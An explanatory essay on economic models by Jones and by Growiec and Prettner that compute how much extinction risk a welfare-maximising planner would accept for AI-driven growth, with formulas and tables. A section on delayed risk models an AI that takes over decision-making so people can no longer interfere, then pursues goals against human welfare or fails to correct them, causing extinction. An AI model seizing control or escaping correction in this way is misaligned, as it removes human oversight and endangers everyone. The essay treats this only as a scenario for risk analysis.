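# When a welfare-maximising society would choose never to build transformative AI

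## The choice and how economists model it

Transformative AI is AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people, and so could fully automate human labour. Some growth economists expect it to raise incomes far faster than any earlier technology. Many AI researchers think it might also wipe out humanity. A small body of economic work weighs both prospects to determine whether society would be better off, in expectation, building the technology or never building it.

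In some of these calculations, society does better by never building transformative AI (TAI). Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach that result over a wide range of assumptions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI ends in human extinction or something close to it. In the abstract of the first version, released in March 2025, they wrote that a person weighing the welfare at stake would spend very large sums on preventing extinction, and that "in some cases, she would prefer not to develop TAI at all".

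They dropped that sentence from the abstract when they revised the paper in April 2026, and the new abstract ends with the claim that the world does too little AI safety research. The result stayed in the text. They had first written in the introduction that society's decision-maker would "frequently" prefer to do without the technology, but they changed this to say that she "may even prefer to refrain" if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero. In the revised conclusion, they write that with realistic risk aversion she would avoid transformative AI "in nearly all scenarios" unless it were almost completely safe, which is, if anything, blunter than the old abstract.

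The authors also lowered their realistic value for the parameter that governs how fast extra consumption loses its value, from 2 in 2025 to 1.5 in 2026. That change raised the immediate extinction risk they would accept from about 0.001% to 0.28%, so the verdict they kept is still strict, but much less so than the original. The paper has since come out in the journal *Economic Modelling*, as Growiec notes on his web page *AI Doom*.

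Their comparison has the same structure as an earlier one by Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked under what conditions society should continue or stop the rapid progress of AI. He first set out the model in a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which is the source of most of the parts described below.

### The planner and her sum

Economists assume the choice is made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks whatever gives society the highest expected welfare. This lets them work out what would be best before asking who could bring it about. The planner has no competitors, so if she decides against transformative AI, nobody else builds it.

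Her measure of welfare is a sum over time. In each year t people consume an amount c(t) and get utility u(c(t)) from it, and the planner adds up the years while giving the later ones less weight:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The discount rate ρ is the yearly rate at which the weight given to future welfare falls. At 2%, a year of life 35 years from now counts about half as much as a year today. A constant yearly utility u that lasts forever is worth u/ρ, or 50 years of present utility at that rate, and extinction forfeits all of it. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5%, which make the same future worth from 500 to 20 years of present utility. Jones also multiplies each year's utility by the number of people alive, but with steady population growth this only shifts the discount rate.

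Consumption per person grows at a rate g0 without transformative AI (baseline growth) and at a rate gAI with it (AI growth). Jones sets baseline growth at 2% a year and AI growth at 10%, and adds an extreme case in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Growiec and Prettner use 1.75% for baseline growth and between 5% and 40% for AI growth. They guess 20% to 30%, reasoning that a fully automated economy could grow about as fast as computing power historically has. Consumption doubles every 35 years at 2% growth and in a little over two years at 30%.

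Transformative AI brings danger as well as faster growth. The simplest way to model the danger is as a one-off risk, δ. Building transformative AI kills everyone at once with probability δ, and otherwise humanity is safe from AI from then on. A modeller can instead spread the danger over time as a yearly hazard, h, the probability of extinction in each year given survival until then. With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving forty years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67%. Background risk is the separate risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which a society faces even if it never builds transformative AI.

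### A ceiling on utility

How much danger the planner will accept depends on what growth is worth to people who are already fairly rich. Jones uses the standard utility function of macroeconomics with a constant, ū, added to it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ (θ in Growiec and Prettner) sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra dollar adds utility in proportion to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value when γ = 1 and three quarters when γ = 2.

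In most economic models the constant ū doesn't affect the choice, because the same people are alive under every option and adding the same number to each year's utility leaves the ranking unchanged. Here nobody is alive in one of the outcomes, so the constant matters a great deal. Jones gives death, and therefore extinction, a utility of zero. He points out that he could have picked another number, but with zero, being alive must have positive utility or the planner would have no reason to avoid extinction. For γ above 1 the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative at every level of consumption, so the total is positive only if ū is large enough.

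When γ is above 1, ū is also a ceiling on utility. As consumption grows, the negative term shrinks towards zero and utility rises towards ū but never passes it. Economists call such utility bounded. Log utility has no ceiling, because the logarithm rises without limit, though slowly. The table below sets average US consumption today to 1 and utility at that level to 6 for both functions, which requires ū = 7 when γ = 2 and ū = 6 in the log case.

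| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility at γ = 2 (7 − 1/c) | Log utility (6 + log c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.69 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.30 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 10.61 |
| 1,000 | 6.999 | 12.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.999999 | 19.82 |
| Infinite | 7 | Infinite |

At γ = 2, the first doubling of consumption adds half of all the utility that further increases in consumption could ever add. Under log utility, every tenfold increase in consumption adds the same 2.3 units of utility, however rich people already are.

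The change at γ = 1 is more gradual than this suggests. With the same starting utility of 6, the ceiling on utility is 6 + 1/(γ−1), which is 7 at γ = 2, 8 at γ = 1.5 and 106 at γ = 1.01. Utility stays far below 106 at any consumption level one could seriously discuss, so a planner with γ = 1.01 behaves much like one with log utility.

Growiec and Prettner write the function as (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ). This is Jones's function with ū fixed at 1/(θ−1) and consumption measured in multiples of bare subsistence, where utility is zero. They assume consumption never drops below that point, so no outcome in their model is worse than extinction. In Jones's version at γ = 2, utility is zero at a seventh of today's average US consumption, a little under $6,000 a year. That would imply that many people in poor countries have lives worse than no life at all, which is a reason not to take the function too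 literally at very low consumption.

### The value of a year of life

The starting utility of 6 comes from what people pay for safety. Jones takes a figure of about $10 million for the value of a statistical life in the United States. A figure of that size means, for example, that people would give up about $1,000 each to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. A 40-year-old may have forty years left, so the $10 million works out at $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption, and this ratio is the value of a life-year, v:

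v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

The numerator is the utility of being alive for a year. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one extra dollar, converts that utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years' worth of consumption. The table counts consumption in units of today's average, so u′(c) · c equals 1 at the starting point, which is why v and u are both 6 there.

The two utility functions diverge as people get richer. At γ = 2 the value of a life-year is 7c − 1, so one doubling of consumption raises it from 6 to 13. Under log utility the same doubling raises it only to 6.7. Rich people with γ = 2 have a lot to lose by dying and little to gain from consuming more, which largely explains the reluctance to gamble in these models.

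The number has an obvious weakness here because it measures how individuals trade money against small risks to themselves, while the planner applies it to human extinction. Jones concedes that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. He adds that many people would think the second much worse, which could make the acceptable risk lower than in his model.

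Growiec and Prettner have a related worry about γ. This one parameter sets both how much people want to smooth their consumption over time and how willing humanity is to gamble with its existence, and these two attitudes may not be linked. They suggest that later work use preferences that separate the two. They also suspect that the few people who in practice decide about AI are less risk-averse than most, and treat log utility as one way to account for this.

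### The comparison

With these parts in hand the decision fits on one line. The planner builds if

(1 − δ) × W(with AI) > W(without AI).

On the left is the welfare of the fast-growing future times the chance of living to see it. The extinction branch has probability δ and a utility of zero, so it drops out. The break-even risk, δ*, is the value of δ that makes the two sides equal:

δ* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI).

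Above δ*, the planner forgoes transformative AI. Jones's own rule also includes a death rate, since AI might cure diseases, but it has the same structure.

A deliberately crude example shows how the ceiling on utility limits the risk a planner will accept. Consumption stays at today's level for ever without AI, but jumps at once to ten times that level and stays there with AI. Because consumption is constant in both futures, the discount rate cancels and the break-even risk of extinction depends only on the utilities in the table. This risk is 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%, at γ = 2 and 1 − 6/8.30, or 28%, under log utility. If AI instead multiplies consumption by a thousand, the planner with log utility will accept a risk of up to 54%, but the planner with γ = 2 will accept only a little over 14%. No increase in consumption would persuade her to accept a risk above one in seven, because her utility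 is already 6 and cannot exceed 7.

Even one in seven is too high, because a society without transformative AI also gets richer and approaches the same ceiling. AI mostly gets it there sooner. With baseline growth of 2% and AI growth of 10%, Jones's break-even risk at γ = 2 is 4.9%.

### Now, later or never

The inequality compares two futures, but the planner has at least three options: build now, build later, or never build. If the inequality fails, she should not build now. She should rule out building altogether only if the inequality would also fail at every later date.

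The obvious thing that could change is δ. Jones says in his conclusion that it may be optimal to delay until the risk is lower, and that calculations like his apply once nobody can lower it any further. In an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause, and corrected code from August 2025 gives optimal pauses longer than zero for some parameter values. Growiec and Prettner's planner, by contrast, cannot choose to delay, only to accept risky AI or live in a world that grows at 1.75% a year for ever without it.

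Delay does not necessarily favour building either, because under bounded utility a richer society has less to gain. In the crude case above, a society that first doubled its consumption by ordinary means would turn down even infinite riches at any risk above one in fourteen. Building later is therefore better than never building only if the risk falls below a threshold that also falls as society grows richer.

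The verdict "never" depends on the assumed curvature of utility (γ), discount rate and value of a life-year, and on the risk staying above break-even. Changing γ from 2 to 1 can reverse the verdict at the same level of risk. Growiec and Prettner expressly decline to predict p(doom), so their verdict is not a forecast, and they ask only how much of that risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. Jones says he is not offering "a sharp answer" on whether to shut AI down, and he leaves aside how anyone would do it. The verdict is not a policy either, because it assumes a planner whose refusal binds the whole world, which no government's refusal does. Growiec and Prettner themselves recommend a large and immediate increase in spending on AI safety and on alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

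## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

Jones works out the acceptable extinction risk in two models. In the first, the planner chooses how many years to run AI before switching it off, and each year brings a further chance of extinction. In the second, the planner takes a single risk of extinction and keeps AI permanently if humanity survives. Jones also considers an AI that lengthens lives, which can raise the acceptable risk to a quarter or more, but the mathematics is easier to follow when higher consumption is the only benefit.

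### Running AI for a while

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and carries a yearly hazard h. After T years consumption per person has risen from c0 to c = c0 · e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−hT). Jones then removes time from the problem. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount c for ever. If the planner never runs AI, consumption stays at c0. With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

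e^(−hT) × u(c) × N/ρ.

The planner picks the T that maximises this. The factor N/ρ multiplies every option equally, so her choice doesn't depend on population size or the discount rate. Intuitively, according to a summary of Jones's 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, she uses AI until the value of the lives lost at the margin exceeds the gain from growth. A larger population or a longer future would increase both in the same proportion.

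Now let her consider one more year. Consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g · c · u′(c) to each later year's utility. Against that, she takes a chance h of losing u(c) in each of those years. The extra year is worth having if

h · u(c) < g · c · u′(c).

Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) turns the utility of a year alive into the value of a life-year, v(c), and the condition becomes h · v(c) < g. She therefore stops at the consumption level c* where

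v(c*) = g/h.

Jones sets the growth rate g at 10% and initially values a year of life at v = 6 years' consumption. If the extinction risk is 1%, then for every future year, the first year of AI brings an expected loss of 0.06 years' consumption and a gain of 0.10, so a welfare-maximising society runs it. But v rises as people get richer, and when it reaches 10 the expected loss equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility. Under log utility, the value of a life-year, v, is 6 + log c, where today's consumption is 1. For v to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55. That takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to 33%. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner switches AI off after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.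 At γ = 3, she stops after 2.4 years.

For comparison, Jones notes that US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Even so, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he calls it surprising that a 55-fold gain could justify a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

If the hazard is 2% instead, the loss from the first year of AI is 0.12, while the gain is still 0.10. The planner never switches AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Doubling the hazard cuts the log-utility planner's use of AI from forty years to none. Jones says that both hazard figures are "completely made up", so the table below also applies his rule to other values. The rows for 1% and 2% are his, and the others follow from the same formulas.

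| Yearly hazard | Log utility: years of AI, total risk | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 26.7 years, 2.6% | 13.7 years, 1.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11.0 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 9.5% | 0.9 years, 1.4% | 0.5 years, 0.7% |
| 2% | None | None | None |

Under log utility, the total risk rises as AI becomes safer, because the planner runs AI for so much longer that it more than offsets the lower hazard. Her accumulated hazard hT is 1 − 6h/g, which approaches 1 as h falls towards zero, so the extinction risk approaches 63%. At γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the hazard.

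The top of the log-utility column is hard to take seriously. Growth of 10% a year for 940 years would multiply consumption by a number with 41 digits, and the planner keeps going only because each further tenfold increase adds as much utility as the last. The 40-year result depends on the same property, but a 55-fold gain is at least imaginable, since Jones estimates that living standards in the United States are already about 50 times those in the least developed countries.

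### When the planner never starts

The planner forgoes AI altogether if the first year is not worth its risk. This happens when today's v is already at or above g/h, or equivalently when

h ≥ g/v.

With 10% growth and v = 6, the threshold is an extinction risk of 1.67% a year. At 30% growth, the top of the range Growiec and Prettner guess, it would be 5% a year.

Curvature does not appear in this condition, and for each γ Jones chooses the constant ū that gives v = 6. Planners with different curvatures therefore agree about the first year of AI and disagree only about when to stop. This holds only if γ is at least 1. Then v rises with consumption, so a planner who rejects the first year would like the second even less. When γ is below 1, v falls as people get richer, and a planner might accept losses in the first few years for the sake of later gains. At γ = 0.5 and a hazard of 2%, for instance,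 expected welfare dips at first and then rises without limit, so she would run AI for ever. Jones leaves such cases aside, as most macroeconomists do.

The threshold is sensitive to v. The figure of 6 assumes consumption of about $40,000 per person, but Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses $56,000 and keeps the value of a whole life at $10 million. That implies a v of about 4.5 and a threshold of 2.2%. The 2% hazard that stops every planner in the table would then no longer do so, though even the planner with log utility would run AI for only about five years.

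Income also matters, because v = 6 describes an American with average consumption. At γ = 2, somebody who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 and would start AI at any hazard below 4%, while somebody who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would refuse at 0.8% or more. Under log utility, which is less curved, the two thresholds are much closer together, at 1.9% and 1.5%. Jones concludes that poor countries may be more willing to gamble on AI than rich ones because, as he says in the SIEPR article, an extra thousand dollars is worth more to the poor.

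A more serious weakness is the assumption that consumption doesn't grow without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Houlden corrects this by letting consumption grow at 2% a year whenever AI is off, and also spreads the risk and the growth over time. With near-log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% hazard, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. At higher curvature, the planner no longer turns AI on.

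His set-up also changes the condition for forgoing. For log utility it becomes

h ≥ (g − g0) / (v + g0/ρ).

The numerator is smaller because it includes only the growth that AI adds to the baseline. The denominator is larger because extinction now destroys a future that would have been richer even without AI. At a discount rate of 2%, the threshold falls from 1.67% to 1.14% a year. At γ = 2, the denominator contains 13 instead of the 7 under log utility, and the threshold drops to 0.62%. A given percentage rise in consumption is worth less to people who will be rich without it, and the more curved the utility function, the less it is worth. The result that curvature doesn't affect the decision to start therefore holds only if nothing besides AI would make people richer.

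### A single gamble

In Jones's other model, the planner either keeps AI permanently or never builds it, so she cannot stop after a few good years. All the extinction risk comes at the start, as a one-off probability δ. On slides from August 2025, Jones calls this the Oppenheimer question, after the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. One advantage of the model is that it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. The planner works out the largest δ she would accept, which readers can compare with their own estimates.

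Consumption now grows over time, at g0 = 2% without AI and gAI = 10% with it. Jones discounts future utility at an effective rate r of 2%, made up of 1% for impatience, net of births, and 1% for mortality. With today's consumption as 1 and γ above 1, utility after t years is

u = ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt)/(γ−1).

The subtracted term is the shortfall from the ceiling, and it shrinks faster when growth is faster or curvature higher. Adding up all future years, with the discount, gives total welfare per person at growth rate g:

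U(g) = ū/r − 1/[(γ−1)(r + (γ−1)g)].

The break-even risk then follows as before:

δ* = 1 − U(g0)/U(gAI).

At γ = 2, where ū is 7, a life at the ceiling for ever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall without AI is 1/0.04 = 25, which leaves 325. With AI it is 1/0.12 = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. Eight extra percentage points of growth for ever therefore raise the value of the future by only about 5%, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

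Jones reports a break-even risk of 35% for γ = 1.01, which approximates log utility, and 1.9% for γ = 3. The formula reproduces both figures. The table adds other growth rates and γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner now treat as realistic.

| AI growth, per year | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 35% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 54% | 13.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
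| 30% | 63% | 14.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 1.67% threshold for a yearly hazard, because the planner here takes the risk once and gets fast growth forever. With a yearly hazard, the planner takes the risk again for each year of fast growth.

### The limit that no growth rate can pass

The last row of the table describes a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite as soon as AI arrives. When γ is above 1 the shortfall then disappears and the future is worth exactly ū/r. Putting this into the formula for δ*, and replacing ū by v + 1/(γ−1), gives

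δ* = 1/[1 + (γ−1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ−1)g0/r].

For γ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. The 1/7 is today's shortfall from the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling, and it is the limit for a society that never grows without AI. The 1/2 accounts for ordinary growth of 2%, which would close half of that shortfall without AI, counted over the whole discounted future. A society that grew faster than 2% without AI would accept less than 7.1%.

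A planner with γ = 2 would therefore not build AI at an extinction risk above 7.1%, however much consumption it would provide. This is the strongest argument for forgoing AI in Jones's paper, because it does not depend on a forecast of AI's effect on growth. Expecting growth of 30% rather than 10% raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 6.3%.

In the SIEPR article, Jones says that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". Harsimony (2024), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, similarly says in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* that going from 10% to infinite growth "barely changes the results". This is roughly right at γ = 2 or 3, where 10% growth already justifies about 70% of the risk that infinite consumption would, but quite wrong at γ = 1.01, where the cutoff rises from 35% to 93%.

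When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and adds that much of economics works with γ above 1. That does not by itself refute log utility, but the case of γ = 1.01 suggests that the problem lies in consumption levels that mean nothing in practice. The ceiling there is 106, against a utility of 6 today, and consumption would have to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^27 for utility to reach even half the ceiling. Nearly all of the difference between 35% and 93% comes from such levels. Even without infinite consumption, a planner with exact log utility who expects 30% growth accepts a risk of 67%, which is already reckless.

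New products may raise the ceiling, a point Houlden attributes to the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited wealth would have bought much less a thousand years ago than it would now, because many of today's medicines, foods and machines did not exist. If AI, and only AI, raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of up to 19% for infinite consumption, instead of 7.1%. This assumption favours AI, since people would go on inventing things without it, but the example shows that the limit depends both on γ and on whether the ceiling can rise.

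### The later figures

The 4.9% comes from the November 2023 working paper, and Jones's later figures are lower. In the May 2024 SIEPR article, he gives 4%. On his August 2025 slides, which review the version published in the *American Economic Review: Insights*, he says the acceptable risk is 33% with log utility and falls to "2% or less" at γ = 2 or 3.

Much of the drop at γ = 2 probably comes from a change in how Jones discounts the future. By April 2024, according to Houlden's description of the model, he had separated the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which the planner discounts later generations. This puts more weight on people born far in the future, who would be rich with or without AI. If the planner discounts later births at 1% a year, and each person discounts their own life at 1% on top of 1% mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10% growth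 is about 2.2%.

For a planner with γ = 2, a range of roughly 2% to 5% therefore summarises Jones's work better than the single figure of 4.9%. The revision makes the case for forgoing AI somewhat stronger. It also shows that a choice about discounting can halve the acceptable risk when growth takes time, even though it has no effect when the planner can switch AI off and all growth comes at once.

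### Why curvature matters more in the single gamble

The curvature of a planner's utility function doesn't affect whether she starts AI in Jones's simpler model, but changing it moves the break-even risk in the single gamble from 35% to 1.9%. There are two reasons for this difference, and we can separate them by changing the numbers in the single gamble.

Suppose first that consumption would not grow without AI, and that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The break-even risk is then about 0.8%, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Consumption stays close to today's level over the years that carry most of the weight, so the planner can decide almost entirely from v, which people's present choices reveal. The same is true when she considers one more year of AI.

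If AI growth is 10% instead, still with no growth otherwise, the break-even risks spread out to 45%, 12% and 7%. They differ this much because survivors would live at consumption levels far above any at which v has been measured, and γ determines how much better those lives are in the model. In the model with an off switch, the planner decides one year at a time and can stop when v gets too high, whereas in the single gamble she has to accept or reject the whole path.

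Baseline growth of 2% then lowers the figures to 36%, 4.9% and 1.9%. With log utility, the risk the planner accepts falls by only a fifth, because she values later gains in consumption nearly as much as early ones. At γ = 2 it falls by well over half, because the early gains matter most to her and ordinary growth would have supplied them anyway.

The amounts Americans pay to avoid small risks can thus help a planner decide whether a first, small step is worth its danger. They are much less useful for judging the whole gamble, because the planner also needs to know how much better life would be at ten or a hundred times today's consumption.

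## Delayed, partial and rising extinction risk

Jones models extinction risk as a single gamble with an immediate danger, and Growiec and Prettner add dangers that come later. An AI could serve people well for decades and then cause their extinction, either through an unforeseen side effect of growth or because its goals shifted as it improved its own software. Their planner must therefore also weigh risks that arrive after fifty years and risks that rise as people get richer.

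### Four steps to extinction

They divide the risk into four steps, each with its own probability. AI arrives within some chosen period with probability p1. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p2, which means that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. After a takeover, its goals conflict with human welfare from the outset with probability p3. If they don't, it may still fail to correct its goals when circumstances change, with probability p4. Two routes lead to extinction, an early one through p3 and a later one through p4, and together they give

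p(doom) = p1 · p2 · p3 + p1 · p2 · (1 − p3) · p4.

Growiec and Prettner call an AI corrigible if it corrects its goals in this way. In AI safety the word usually describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nobody can do that after a takeover, so here the AI must correct itself. It has to update its understanding of human welfare as new facts come in, and preserve that understanding through each round of self-improvement. Their examples of failure include a pollutant whose danger becomes apparent only after years of use, and an AI that stops working and leaves behind people who no longer know how to run the machines that feed them. Growiec and Prettner also count permanent loss of human control over the future as doom, and assign it zero utility, the same as extinction.

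If each of the four probabilities is 50%, p(doom) is 19% and the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6%. If AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, but each kind of failure has only a 10% chance, p(doom) is 15% and the chance of a good takeover is 65%. A planner who counts the gains as well as p(doom) would judge the two cases very differently, even though p(doom) is similar in both.

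The planner decides whether AI arrives, so she doesn't need p1. The welfare comparisons are conditional on a takeover, so p2 drops out too. This leaves p3 + (1 − p3) · p4, the risk given a takeover, which is 75% in the first example rather than 19%. A published estimate of p(doom) is therefore too low to compare with the thresholds below, unless its author thinks AI is certain to arrive and take over.

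### What AI can add, and what each danger costs

In their main case, Growiec and Prettner set γ to 1.5, the discount rate to 3% and AI growth to 30%. The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. She accepts an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. If there is an immediate risk of 0.003% and a second risk in year 50, the second must be below 1.2%. If AI brings a yearly extinction hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, she never builds it.

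The first three verdicts look unrelated, but they come from a single number. At γ = 1.5 their utility function is

u = 2 − 2/√C,

where C is consumption in multiples of bare subsistence. Their results imply that C is about 47,000 today, an extreme scale that makes survival very valuable compared with further consumption. Today's utility is then already 99.5% of the ceiling. The remaining shortfall is 0.46%. Ordinary growth of 1.75% reduces it over time, to a discounted average of 0.36% over the whole future, and growth of 30% reduces that average to 0.08%. The difference, 0.28% of the future's welfare, is everything that AI has to offer this planner.

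Because utility is very close to its ceiling in every year of either future, the expected loss from extinction is approximately the probability of extinction multiplied by the share of the discounted future it removes. Extinction in year T removes a share e^(−ρT). The planner builds AI if the expected loss is below 0.28%.

| Danger | Expected share of the future lost | Condition for building |
|---|---|---|
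| Extinction at once, with probability δ | δ | δ below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction in year T | e^(−0.03T) | T of at least 196 years |
| 0.003% at once, then probability p4 in year 50 | 0.003% + 0.22 × p4 | p4 below 1.2% |

The 196 years and the 0.28% are two forms of the same condition. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the total weight, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. The two figures are therefore not separate evidence of how cautious the planner is.

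The third row depends heavily on its inputs. If the later failure came in year 100, the planner would accept a probability of up to 5.6% instead of 1.2%. If the immediate risk were 0.2% instead of 0.003%, she would accept a failure in year 50 only if its probability were below about 0.4%, since the immediate risk would already offset most of what AI can add.

With the same utility curvature and AI growth, Jones's model allows an immediate extinction risk of 14%, fifty times as much as Growiec and Prettner's. Most of that gap comes from the scale of the utility function rather than from Growiec and Prettner's addition of delayed dangers.

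### Why patience cuts both ways

Under log utility, a more patient planner accepts a larger immediate risk but requires a longer delay before certain extinction. The table shows both effects for AI growth of 30%. The log-utility figures come from Growiec and Prettner, and the figures for γ = 1.5 follow from the formulas above.

| Discount rate | Log utility: immediate risk accepted | Log utility: earliest date for certain extinction | γ = 1.5: immediate risk accepted | γ = 1.5: earliest date for certain extinction |
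|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 30 years | 0.28% | 118 years |

An immediate gamble stakes one whole future against another. Under log utility, the break-even risk is

δ* = (gAI − g0) / (gAI + ρ · log C),

where C is today's consumption. The fast-growing society pulls further ahead in utility every year and never stops doing so. A patient planner gives more weight to the late years, when its lead is greatest, and so has more to gain relative to what she might lose. As ρ falls towards zero, δ* approaches 1 − g0/gAI, or 94%.

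If extinction comes at a known later date, all the benefits of AI come before that date and all the losses come after it. A more patient planner gives more weight to the losses, so she agrees to build AI only if extinction comes later.

Both effects apply when failure may come in year 50. With log utility and a discount rate of 0.2%, the 50-year delay hardly matters, and the planner accepts a failure probability of up to 89%, almost the same as for immediate extinction. At a discount rate of 1%, she accepts up to 84%. At 3%, she accepts even certain failure, because she requires only 42 years before it happens.

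Growiec and Prettner describe patience as raising tolerance of immediate risk in general, but their own figures at γ = 1.5 mostly show the opposite. With bounded utility, AI's welfare advantage shrinks as the slower-growing society approaches the same ceiling. A patient planner gives more weight to distant centuries, when AI adds almost nothing to welfare but extinction would still eliminate it. At a discount rate of 0.2%, she accepts an immediate extinction risk of only 0.08%. A very impatient planner also gains little from AI, because faster growth takes time to pay off. Tolerance peaks at only 0.28%, at a discount rate of about 3.6%. The 3% rate in the main case is therefore close to the one most favourable to AI, and no other rate would noticeably increase the immediate risk the planner accepts.

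The discount rate may itself depend on the risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that any constant extinction hazard should be added in full to the discount rate. Births can make up for individual deaths, at least for a family or a society, but nothing makes up for extinction. People who come to think extinction is more likely should therefore discount the future more, which weakens their reason to prevent it. Suppose a society with a discount rate of 3% came to expect a further extinction hazard of 2% a year, whatever it did about AI. It would then discount at 5% and, according to the table, would accept certain extinction from AI after 118 years instead of 196.

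### A hazard that rises with consumption

The fourth verdict, that the planner never builds AI, concerns a danger that increases with wealth. Growiec and Prettner have in mind side effects such as pollution, or weapons that become deadlier with technical progress. They write the yearly hazard as

h(t) = ε · log C(t) = ε · (log C0 + gAI · t),

where C0 is consumption at the takeover and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard. Consumption grows exponentially, so its logarithm, and with it the hazard, rises by the same amount each year. Extinction becomes certain in the long run. In earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, from which the idea comes, a richer society spends more on safety and can bring the hazard down again. Here the AI has fixed its goals before anyone notices the danger, and spends nothing.

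"Never" is too strong, however. If ε were zero, the future with AI would be better than the future without it by 0.28%. A small enough ε makes the expected loss from extinction arbitrarily small, because discounting limits the damage from extinction in the distant future. The planner must therefore be indifferent at some positive value of ε. Solving the paper's equation gives a value of about 0.000004.

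With that value, the hazard starts at about 1 in 23,000 a year and reaches 1 in 6,000 after a century. The chance of extinction in the first hundred years is about 1%, and humanity's expected survival time is roughly 1,100 years. The planner accepts any hazard of this form that rises more slowly.

The most likely explanation is that Growiec and Prettner's numerical method missed a solution. In the 2025 version of the paper, they noted under the table for this scenario that a dash meant the method had found no value, and then concluded that the planner always prefers to do without AI. That does not follow, because the method can fail to find a value that exists. It also found none in one case with near-log utility, where AI growth is 5% and the discount rate is 3%, although the equation has a solution near 0.0002. For AI growth of 10%, it did find a value, 0.00042. Growiec and Prettner released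 their replication files in May 2026, so others can test the solver.

The 2025 version contains an error in the opposite direction. It reports that, at γ = 2, the planner would accept a 30% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 30% risk of later extinction, if the later danger came at least 1,785 years after the takeover. But a planner who rejects an immediate risk of 0.002% would also reject an immediate risk of 30%, however late the second danger came. The revised paper replaces this case with the one about year 50.

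The 2026 version gives a better idea of how much rising risk the planner will tolerate, because it includes a variant in which the hazard increases with consumption but levels off at a ceiling. In the main case she accepts a ceiling of up to 0.0088% a year, or just under 0.9% over a century. With log utility the limit is 1.65% a year, almost two hundred times higher, and at γ = 2 it is 0.000036% a year. The limit is still very strict at γ = 1.5, but it depends on the assumptions in the same way as the other limits.

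### The cases without a number

Many entries in Growiec and Prettner's tables are labels ("no TAI", "TAI" or "not defined") instead of thresholds. "No TAI" covers three different situations, and only one of them is much of an argument against building TAI.

The first arises when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.7, one of the values considered, utility grows at about 0.3 times the rate of consumption, or 0.525% a year without AI. If the discount rate is lower than that, such as 0.2%, each year adds more discounted utility than the year before, so the total is infinite. Any future that ends at a fixed date has finite welfare, so the planner rejects AI however rich it would make people, even if extinction were a million years away.

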